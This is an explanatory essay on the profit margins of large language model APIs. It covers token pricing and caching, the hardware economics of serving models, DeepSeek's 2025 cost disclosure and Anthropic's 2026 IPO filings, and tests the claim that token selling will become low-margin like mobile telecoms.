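# Profit margins on large language model APIs and the comparison with telecoms

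## What a model API sells and how its profit is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people use these models in chat applications like ChatGPT, but businesses more often use them through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send the model a request and get text back. The seller charges for each request by the number of tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data that the model reads or writes. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in *Pricing* that a token of English is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word.

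### How a request becomes a bill

Sellers quote several prices, each per million tokens. Input tokens are what the customer sends, including the question, the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes. They cost more, five times as much for the leading models, because the model has to produce them one after another. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, according to its price list, *Flagship models*.

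Sellers also price repeated input separately. Software often sends the same long document with every question about it, and the seller can store the document's processed form (the cache) to skip most of the work next time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes, $20 to store it for 12 hours, and $0.40 to read it back, which is a twentieth of the ordinary input price.

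Suppose a lawyer's software sends the model a 15,000-word contract, or about 20,000 tokens, with a 500-token question, and gets a 1,000-token answer.

| | Tokens | No caching | First question, storing the contract for 30 minutes | Later question, reading the contract from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 20,000 | $0.160 | $0.200 | $0.008 |
| Question | 500 | $0.004 | $0.004 | $0.004 |
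| Answer | 1,000 | $0.040 | $0.040 | $0.040 |
| Total | 21,500 | $0.204 | $0.244 | $0.052 |

Storing the contract adds four cents to the first question and saves about fifteen on every later one. It also does something odd to the average price. Without caching the seller earns $9.49 per million tokens on this request; with the contract already in the cache it earns $2.42. A seller's average revenue per token can therefore drop by three quarters while its price list stays exactly as it was, simply because customers have learned to use the cache. (The seller's costs drop too, since it does less work.)

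Prices also depend on how quickly the customer needs the answers. Both OpenAI and Anthropic halve their rates for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and can wait for the results, so the uncached request above would cost 10.2 cents. OpenAI's Fast mode costs twice the standard rate, and its Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from then on. Some extras are charged separately from tokens, such as web searches at $10 per thousand.

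List prices alone are not enough to compare sellers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at the same $8 and $40 as GPT-6.2 Astra, with cache reads at $0.20 instead of $0.40. The lawyer's later question would then cost 4.8 cents instead of 5.2, but only if both companies split the contract into the same number of tokens, which they are not required to do. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, ask the US securities regulator to impose a common definition of the token, partly for this reason. Anthropic also negotiates volume discounts with the largest buyers case by case, so they may pay less than the list price.

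A monthly subscription instead charges a fixed price for an allowance of use. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists the Claude Pro plan at $20 a month and the Max plans at $100 or $200. At Fable 5.2's list price, $20 would buy 98 uncached requests like the lawyer's. A Pro subscriber pays $20 however much of the allowance they use, so each extra request reduces the seller's profit on that subscriber. An extra request from an API customer adds to the seller's profit as long as its price exceeds the cost of answering it. Some contracts combine both kinds of charge. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations, for example, charges from $20 a month per user and bills usage at API rates on top. Sacra puts usage-based sales at 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions at 21%.

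### Who sells tokens, and who pays whom

In the most direct arrangement, the customer buys from a company that trains its own models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or China's DeepSeek. The customer pays this model company the 20.4 cents, and the company buys or rents the computers.

Many businesses would rather buy model access through a cloud provider they already have a contract with. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and run marketplaces where their customers can also buy other companies' software, including Claude. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue arrives this way, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Billing varies by service. Amazon operates Amazon Bedrock and invoices the customer. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic counts the tokens and reports the charge every hour to Microsoft's marketplace, and the charge appears as a single line on the customer's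 Microsoft bill. The cloud provider keeps a cut of the sale and Anthropic gets the rest, though Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each provider. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic computing power, so some of Anthropic's share may go back to them.

A host sells access to models it did not train. Some developers make this possible by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, subject to a licence. For example, Fireworks, an American host, sells access to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers pay Fireworks, which pays for the computers. Moonshot receives any payment its licence requires, but many open licences require none.

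Routers offer many models through one API and pass each request to a provider. Customers of OpenRouter, the best-known router, buy credit in advance. According to OpenRouter's *Pricing*, the fee on credit purchases is 5.5% under the Standard plan and 8% under the Business plan. OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the company then deducts the provider's list price for each request, with no markup. The model company still charges 20.4 cents for the lawyer's uncached request, and the router earns about 1.1 cents on top. Customers can also use their own account with a provider, which then bills them directly, and OpenRouter charges 5% on such usage only above $25,000 a month. These fees are a small percentage of a large volume of spending, and in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion.

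### From revenue to profit

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, while fixed cost stays the same however many units a company sells. In *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans treats running a finished model for customers as a marginal cost and training it as a fixed one. This distinction holds over several years but can mislead over a few months, because a company may have to order computing capacity long before it needs it. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, so Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that has leased its planes and must pay for them whether or not the seats fill.

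Three measures of profit each count more of these costs than the last. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service. For a company that sells tokens, this is mainly the serving cost, which is the cost of running the finished model to answer requests. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all operating costs, including research, training, staff and sales. Return on invested capital is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital tied up in the business, such as servers and buildings. Of the three, it comes closest to showing investors whether their capital would have earned more elsewhere.

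Suppose a fictional model company, Larkspur, sells $10 billion of tokens a year. All its figures here are invented. It has just bought $15 billion of servers, which it expects to last five years, so it records $3 billion of depreciation each year. Power, upkeep and operations staff cost another $2 billion. Serving cost is therefore $5 billion and gross margin is 50%, which is higher than most manufacturers earn. Training, research, sales and administration cost $4 billion more. That leaves an operating profit of $1 billion, or 10% of revenue, and $0.8 billion after tax at 20%. Larkspur has $16 billion invested in the business, made up of the servers and $1 billion for day-to-day needs, so its return on invested capital is 5%. If its investors could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, Larkspur is a poor investment despite its healthy gross margin.

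The other columns of the table each change one assumption.

| Invented figures, $ billion | Larkspur | Servers last seven years | Prices 10% lower, same volume | Twice the volume, same prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Serving cost | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 59% | 44% | 50% |
| Training, research, sales, administration | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
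| Operating profit | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Operating margin | 10% | 19% | 0% | 30% |
| After-tax operating profit | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Invested capital | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Return on invested capital | 5% | 9% | 0% | 15% |

A 10% price cut eliminates the whole operating profit but still leaves a gross margin of 44%. Doubling the volume triples the return, because Larkspur has to buy twice as many servers but trains the model only once. Much of the disagreement about token sellers is over whether they are heading for lower prices or higher volume, and whether the $4 billion stays fixed as they grow.

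The seven-year column changes only the accountant's estimate of how long the servers last. Evans points out that outsiders do not know whether to assume AI servers last five years or seven. If Larkspur assumes seven and has to replace the servers after five, it will have reported profits it never earned.

Measures of profit also depend on who owns the servers. Had Larkspur rented them for exactly $3 billion a year, its margins would be the same, but it would have only $1 billion of its own capital invested and would report a return of 80%. No sensible owner would accept that rent. An owner who wanted 10% a year on the $15 billion would charge about $4.5 billion, turning Larkspur's $1 billion profit into a loss of half a billion. Real companies switch between these arrangements. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service from cloud providers and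 now increasingly leases the equipment itself, which its accountants treat more like an investment. Its margins before and after the change are therefore not quite comparable.

Cloud sales also make companies' figures harder to compare. When a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Accounting rules allow either treatment, depending on which company controls the sale and is responsible to the customer for delivery. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* adds that Anthropic counts the provider's cut as a sales and marketing expense, not as one of the direct costs used to calculate gross margin.

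Suppose, again with invented figures, that the cloud provider keeps $20 of the $100 and that answering the requests costs $40. Under Anthropic's method, the gross margin is 60%, and the $40 left after the provider's cut is 40% of revenue. Under OpenAI's method, revenue is $80, the gross margin is 50%, and the same $40 is 50% of revenue. Anthropic's method therefore gives a higher gross margin but a lower operating margin, although the cash is identical. The difference is modest for Anthropic as a whole. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that switching methods would lower its revenue by 6 to 10%. Return on invested capital is the same under both methods, because the profit in dollars and the capital are the same.

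The claim to be tested is that competition will hold token sellers to thin profits, as it did the companies that carry mobile data. Evans makes the argument most fully. He expects that once the present shortage of computing capacity eases, selling access to models will drift towards low-margin infrastructure, and the companies building products on top of the models will take most of the profit. He thinks the market is now heading that way, but allows that something could change its direction. He does not say which margin he means by "low-margin". His comparison is based on how little the owners of mobile networks gained from an enormous growth in traffic, so return on invested capital is the measure that fits it best. By that measure, he could still be right even if token sellers had gross margins of 50%.

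## What it costs to produce a token

Chips account for most of the cost of serving a model, and a chip costs nearly as much per hour idle as it does busy. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the seller can produce per hour of chip time.

### From prompt to answer

The lawyer's uncached request from the last section has 20,500 tokens of contract and question and a 1,000-token answer. In this example, it goes to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model Meta released in 2024, on a server with eight H100s. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA, whose chips run most language models. The model has 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes of the server's memory.

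Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The server first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. It has all 20,500 tokens from the start and can process them in parallel, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. As a result, the speed of the arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. Prefill requires 2.9 quadrillion operations, and eight H100s can do at most 8 quadrillion a second, so it takes at least 0.36 seconds.

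Writing the answer, a stage called decode, is much slower. The model has to generate each token before it can start the next, so the server runs the whole model 1,000 times, and each run reads all 140 gigabytes of parameters from memory again. Together the eight chips can read 26.4 terabytes a second. Each token therefore takes at least 5.3 milliseconds and the answer at least 5.3 seconds, although the arithmetic would take less than 0.02 seconds. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read their own memory, and the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time.

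That idle arithmetic can serve other customers. If fifty people are waiting for answers from the same model, the server can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each of the fifty. This is batching, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, expresses its effect in a short formula:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, C the arithmetic operations per second and b the number of requests in the batch. The first term is the time to read the parameters, which does not depend on the batch size. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with the batch. Until the second term reaches the first, adding a request does not slow the others. On H100s with two-byte parameters, the two terms are equal at about 300 requests.

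At $2 per GPU-hour, the eight-chip server costs $16 an hour. Serving one customer at a time would cost $23.57 per million output tokens, while serving 300 at once would cost 8 cents per million. No seller saves that much, because chips run below their rated speeds, lose time passing data to one another, and have to read data other than the parameters.

### Other ways to cut the work

The extra reading comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Recomputing everything about the contract for every token of the answer would be far too slow, so the server stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache. It has to read this cache for every token it writes. Each customer's cache is different, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per customer.

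With long documents, reading the cache can outweigh every other cost. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters whose cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, generating each token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache. At $2 per GPU-hour, this alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, however many customers share the server.

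Developers have responded by redesigning attention. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts the amount of data read to a sixth but requires more arithmetic. *Position* (2026), a paper that analyses serving as an industrial process, cites DeepSeek's report that its later V4 needs about 10% as much cache as V3.2 and 27% as much arithmetic per token.

A seller that offers repeated input at a lower price stores the KV cache so that it doesn't have to repeat the prefill. The lawyer's stored contract takes up memory that could have held another customer's request, which is one reason for sellers to charge for storage.

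Most large models now save arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. It therefore needs about 3% as much arithmetic as a conventional model of the same size, but the seller still has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory.

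This design also means that batching saves little unless the batch is large. Suppose each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random. For a single request, the server reads 3% of the experts. Ten requests mostly use different experts, so the server reads 27% of them, or 2.7% per request, which is hardly a saving. For 100 requests it reads 96%, just under 1% per request, and for 1,000 it reads them all, or 0.1% per request. A seller with heavy traffic can therefore serve such a model far more cheaply than one with few requests, even if both use the same chips and the same free software.

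Storing each parameter in fewer bits also reduces the amount of data to be read. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's model gives a cost of 70 cents per million tokens at 16 bits per parameter, 37 cents at 8 bits and 23 cents at 4 bits. The 4-bit version is also about 50% faster than the 16-bit one. Rounding can make the answers worse, which Erdil's model does not measure, but developers have become comfortable with quite coarse rounding. For example, DeepSeek-V4 uses 4-bit numbers for its experts, according to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang.

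Speculative decoding lets a large model produce more than one token per run. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single run, much as it would read a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that one. Tokens are accepted or rejected in a way that gives the text the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. If each token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a four-token draft yields about three tokens per run on average. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost, and concludes that a seller without it would struggle to compete.

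Large sellers also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, so that a long prompt from one customer does not delay answers to others. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and hosts such as Fireworks among the companies that do this in production.

### The cost formula

All of these techniques work by raising the number of tokens a server can produce per second, or by letting the seller use cheaper hardware. The cost then follows from

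cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second at full load × 3,600 × utilisation)

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour and utilisation is the share of capacity that is doing paid work.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports throughput for a DeepSeek model running on 12 servers, each with eight H100s. Each server doing decode produced 22,300 output tokens per second. At $16 per server-hour, the cost at full load is $16,000,000 ÷ (22,300 × 3,600), or 20 cents per million output tokens, which matches LMSYS's figure. Prefill, in which a server reads the prompt, is an additional cost. Each server doing prefill processed 52,300 tokens per second, which works out to 8.5 cents per million input tokens.

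Demand rises and falls during the day, and sellers need spare capacity for surges. *Position* reports observed utilisation of 30% to 70%. With the same model and chips, the 20-cent cost rises to 28 cents at 70% utilisation and 66 cents at 30%.

Idle capacity also affects prices. A seller whose servers are two-thirds empty has already paid for them, so an extra request costs it little more than electricity. *Position* puts the energy use of a model with about 65 billion parameters at roughly 3.5 joules per token on an H100 with a batch of eight, or about one kilowatt-hour per million tokens. With 4-bit numbers, it is about a third of that. The seller can therefore gain from a sale at almost any price, even one too low to cover the cost of buying more servers.

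### How speed raises the cost

The seller sets a server's tokens per second at full load by deciding how fast each customer's answer should arrive, although the formula uses a single value for each server. Bigger batches let a chip produce more tokens per second in total, but each customer waits longer for each token.

Erdil's full model calculates this trade-off from a language model's design and a chip's specifications. It searches different batch sizes and numbers of chips for the cheapest way to reach each speed. It assumes that H100s cost $2 an hour, that they sustain 70% of their rated arithmetic throughput and 75% of their rated memory bandwidth, and that the operator always picks the best arrangement.

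Splitting a model over more chips speeds it up at first, because each chip has fewer parameters to read. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as chips are added. In a simplified version of the calculation, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s, and adding a twenty-seventh would slow it down. Larger models have a lower top speed, which for conventional designs is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters.

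Erdil compared these results with speeds and prices that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024. Fireworks, the fastest host using NVIDIA chips, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. According to the simplified calculation, both speeds were at least half the maximum, and both prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. If that is right, more than half of what customers paid went to renting chips, so Fireworks' gross margin was below 50%.

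The full model did less well at first, implying that nobody could serve Llama 3 70B at the speed and price Fireworks was offering, even with 8-bit parameters. Adding speculative decoding to the model made that speed and price feasible. This explanation is reasonable because hosts had good reason to use the technique, but Erdil inferred its use from the mismatch.

To predict which speed sellers will choose, Erdil also assumes that a token's value to the buyer rises with some power of its speed, and finds that a power of about three fits the market data. Taken literally, this means buyers would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. That is hard to believe of most buyers, and the exponent may be compensating for something the model leaves out. Erdil's conclusion that the model predicts the facts without having been fitted to the data is a little generous, since this exponent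 was chosen to fit market data. The model is best read as a guide, accurate to within a factor of about two, to what good engineers could achieve with a language model whose design is public.

More recent measurements confirm that the trade-off between speed and cost is steep. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Delivering tokens ten times as fast therefore made each one cost about 30 times as much. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) derives the same pattern from the timing of H100s and the newer B200s, with cost rising ever more steeply as speed approaches the hardware's limit. Higher prices for faster answers thus partly reflect higher costs.

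### DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025

Model companies rarely publish how much their servers produce. DeepSeek did on March 1, 2025, in an article on the Chinese site Zhihu that Pandaily reported in *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The figures cover 24 hours of all its services, which ran on the V3 and R1 models.

According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for export to China. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the day's cost was 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2, or $87,072.

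DeepSeek calculated the revenue it would have earned if it had sold every token at the full price of R1, its more expensive model. The servers handled 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens.

| | Tokens (billion) | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,100 |
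| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and rounding in the cache share explains the small difference. Subtracting the cost leaves a theoretical profit of $474,955. That is 545% of the cost, which news reports called the profit margin. As a share of revenue, the margin was 84.5%.

According to the published speeds, a server doing prefill handled about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and a server doing decode produced about 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's traffic needed 95 servers for input and 131 for output, or about 227 in all, which matches the reported average. The same speeds imply a cost of about 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. Output therefore cost five times as much as input, the same ratio as in the price lists of today's leading models.

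DeepSeek's real revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure. V3 sold for less than R1, the company discounted its API at night, and people using its website and app paid nothing. DeepSeek did not say how much it took in. It needed to collect 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the $87,072, and that would have left nothing for research, training or staff.

The cost figure is low partly because it covers only the servers DeepSeek was using for inference at each moment. At night, DeepSeek moved idle servers to research and training. In *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, Lee gives the peak as 2,224 GPUs and the average as 1,814. A host with no research or training to run would have had to pay for the peak number all day, which would have cost about $107,000 and still left a theoretical margin of 81%.

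In early 2025, a skilled operator could serve a strong model for a small fraction of its list price. Chips and models have changed a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence of what any model costs to serve today.

### Measurements on newer chips

SemiAnalysis now runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures how fast different chips serve open-weight models. It converts the results into dollars using estimates of what it costs a large cloud company to own and run each chip. These costs are lower than rental prices because they leave out the owner's markup.

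SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with NVIDIA's GB200, which links 72 newer chips so closely that they can work almost as one chip. At 54 tokens per second per user, running R1 costs 59 cents per million tokens on H100s and 8.2 cents on GB200s. These figures count input and output tokens together.

Other results come from a workload that SemiAnalysis calls AgentX. It replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which the model works through a task in many steps and rereads the growing record of the session at each one. Quilici and colleagues found that the median request to DeepSeek V4 had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. In one test on NVIDIA's B300 chips, more than 90% of the input came from the cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance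 per Dollar* give these costs for such sessions:

| Model | Chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 103 | $0.008 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 168 | $0.029 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 234 | $0.11 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 | 42 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 | 66 | $0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 | 89 | $0.20 |

The cost of $0.008 per million tokens counts all tokens, and almost all of them are cached input. Dividing the whole cost of a median request by its 413 output tokens gives about $1.70 per million output tokens.

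Software improvements keep lowering these costs on chips that sellers already own. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compares results from autumn 2026 with those from one or two months earlier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became 56% cheaper to serve on two kinds of NVIDIA chip and 40% cheaper on an AMD chip. Most of the other costs it lists also fell, by between 21% and 81%, though one rose by 7%. Gains are fastest for new models because the first software for them is often poor. SemiAnalysis recorded a more than hundredfold gain for DeepSeek V4 on AMD chips in the 26 days after the model's release.

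A seller that halves its costs without changing its prices increases its margin. But much of the software that cuts costs is free, so hosts running the same open-weight model can download the same improvement. A company gains an advantage over its rivals only if it has better private software or traffic that suits its servers unusually well.

NVIDIA says that its next generation of chips, Rubin, will cut the cost of a token to a tenth of what it is on the current Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate a smaller gain. They put the cost of owning a Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour, against $1.84 for a GB200, and estimate that Rubin reduces the cost of a token by a factor of about 1.5 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and by a factor of three at 200. The largest gains in NVIDIA's charts come from comparing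 Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Even the smaller estimate is provisional, because it relies on results that the cloud company CoreWeave published from a pre-production machine, and Rubin's software should also improve.

### Why outside estimates disagree

Careful estimates of the cost per token for the same model can differ tenfold, partly because some include input tokens and others count only output. DeepSeek's cost of $87,072 comes to 11 cents per million tokens counting both input and output, or 52 cents per million counting only output.

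Speed accounts for more of the difference in cost. DeepSeek's 11 cents is far below the 59 cents that SemiAnalysis reports for R1 on H100s, even though DeepSeek assumed a rent higher than SemiAnalysis' ownership cost. But DeepSeek's users were getting 20 to 22 tokens per second, while those in the SemiAnalysis comparison were getting 54.

The mix of requests can matter even more. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports a cost of $2.10 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300, running at 200 tokens per second with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The agent sessions in the table above, which are long and read mostly from the cache, cost between 3 and 11 cents per million tokens at speeds above and below 200 tokens per second. Part of the gap may reflect later software, since the GB300 could not reach that speed on agent sessions in the earlier comparison.

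Outsiders also have to guess the size of closed models, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes it for its leading models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which they believe is similar in size. Suppose they are right, and that the newer Fable 5.2 costs the same to serve. Suppose also that a typical request has 88,000 input tokens, 95% of them read from the cache, and 413 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's list prices, Anthropic would charge 6.8 cents for that request, or 77 cents per million tokens. The next table starts from the cheapest Kimi K3 result and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the earlier changes.

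| Assumption | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin, counting only chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned and fully used, 42 tokens per second for each user | $0.10 | 87% |
| 89 tokens per second | $0.20 | 74% |
| Utilisation of 50% | $0.40 | 48% |
| Chips rented at 1.7 times the owner's cost | $0.68 | 12% |

None of these steps is extreme. A utilisation of 50% is in the middle of the observed range. The 1.7 is DeepSeek's $2 rent divided by the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives for owning an H100 in July 2026. Those figures are more than a year apart, so the true markup could be smaller or larger. Lee put long-term rents in early 2025 at $1.75 to $2.50. Other plausible changes, such as newer chips, better private software or a smaller model than Kimi K3, would raise the margin, while discounts to large customers would lower it. Outsiders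 who agree about how the hardware works may still report margins as different as 80% and 20%, because they have to guess the utilisation, speed and rent that Anthropic knows.

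## What company accounts show about margins

Anthropic removed some of this guesswork in the autumn of 2026, when it published accounts to sell shares to the public. It filed a registration statement, called an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26, and an amendment on November 2 that added the third quarter. Auditors have checked the accounts for 2025 but not those for 2026.

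Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The SEC declared the registration effective the next day, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83. At that price, the 956 million new shares it was selling were worth about $79 billion before the banks' fees.

### Anthropic's three quarters

The quarterly results in the table come from the November 2 amendment, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Sacra and Rijo, 2026). Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives the first-quarter figures for compute and adjusted margin.

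| 2026, $ billion | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of that expense | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic calls revenue per dollar of compute its "compute efficiency", according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

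Compute takes 58 cents of each dollar, but the remaining 42 cents are not the gross margin. Gross margin subtracts only the cost of delivering the service, while the compute line covers everything Anthropic does with its computers, including training new models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion and estimates that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, give the cost of the tokens served to customers as $2.4 billion, or 27% of the bill.

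The ratio can therefore change while the cost of a token stays the same. Over the first half, Anthropic earned $1.82 per dollar of compute. If it had spent half as much on computing that did not serve customers, it would have earned $2.87 per dollar.

### What the gross margin leaves out

Serving customers cost $2.4 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of 85%. That is close to the top of the last section's range of 12% to 87% for Fable 5.2. Herrera and Kahn also report that the cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, so it must have been about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue was then $1.2 billion, which would put the margin at only 12%.

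An 85% margin would be high even for a software company, but it depends on which costs Anthropic counts as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic excludes the cut of sales that cloud providers take, which it treats as a marketing expense. If that cut comes to 6 to 10% of revenue, as the person familiar with its finances told Axios, subtracting it lowers the margin to between 75% and 79%.

The cost of serving free users is harder to classify, because a company can treat it as a cost of delivering its service or as a marketing expense. Suppose $1 billion of the fictional Larkspur's $5 billion serving cost goes to free users. Moving that $1 billion to the marketing budget raises its gross margin from 50% to 60% but leaves its operating margin at 10%. If Anthropic leaves free use of Claude out of the $2.4 billion, the 85% margin covers paying customers only. Spare capacity raises a similar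 problem. Servers kept available for customers by day and used to train models at night, as some of DeepSeek's were, could reasonably be counted as a serving cost or a training cost.

Gross margin excludes training costs by definition, and for Anthropic they matter far more than any of these choices. Herrera and Kahn put research and development computing at $9.7 billion in the first half, which is more than the whole compute bill, so the figure presumably includes researchers' pay and other costs. On that reading, for each dollar of revenue in the first half, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers, 60 cents on research and development, and 30 cents on sales, administration and everything else, including the cloud providers' cuts, for a loss of about 4 cents.

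Futurum Group reported a much lower gross margin of roughly 50%, and a forecast of 77% by 2028. Both figures come from internal projections that Anthropic shared with investors before the end of the second quarter. The lower margin may reflect a different definition, and the margin was probably rising so fast that a few months would make a large difference. The 77% forecast is weak evidence about 2028 because the projections have already turned out too cautious about profit and revenue. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter and made $974 million. It forecast revenue of $70 billion for 2028, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was already selling at a rate of $68 billion a year.

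### From a profit to a loss

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. Compute accounted for $4.3 billion of that increase, and matching employees' charitable donations accounted for up to another $2 billion.

The compute bill included $5 billion for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Only part of the $5 billion, the premium over multi-year prices, is a penalty for booking late. A 13% premium would account for the whole $567 million operating loss. A 50% premium would have cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion, and without it revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.07, almost exactly the same as in the second quarter. Anthropic may simply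 have run out of the capacity it had booked, with no underlying change in how profitable its tokens were.

The donation charge has even less to do with the price of tokens. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts to charity with its own shares, which dilutes existing shareholders' stakes but uses no cash. The company's adjusted operating margin excludes these matching donations and share-based pay. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, while adjusted profit in dollars rose slightly. Excluding the donations is reasonable for judging the business of selling tokens, but excluding share-based pay is more generous to the company, because employees who received no shares would want higher salaries.

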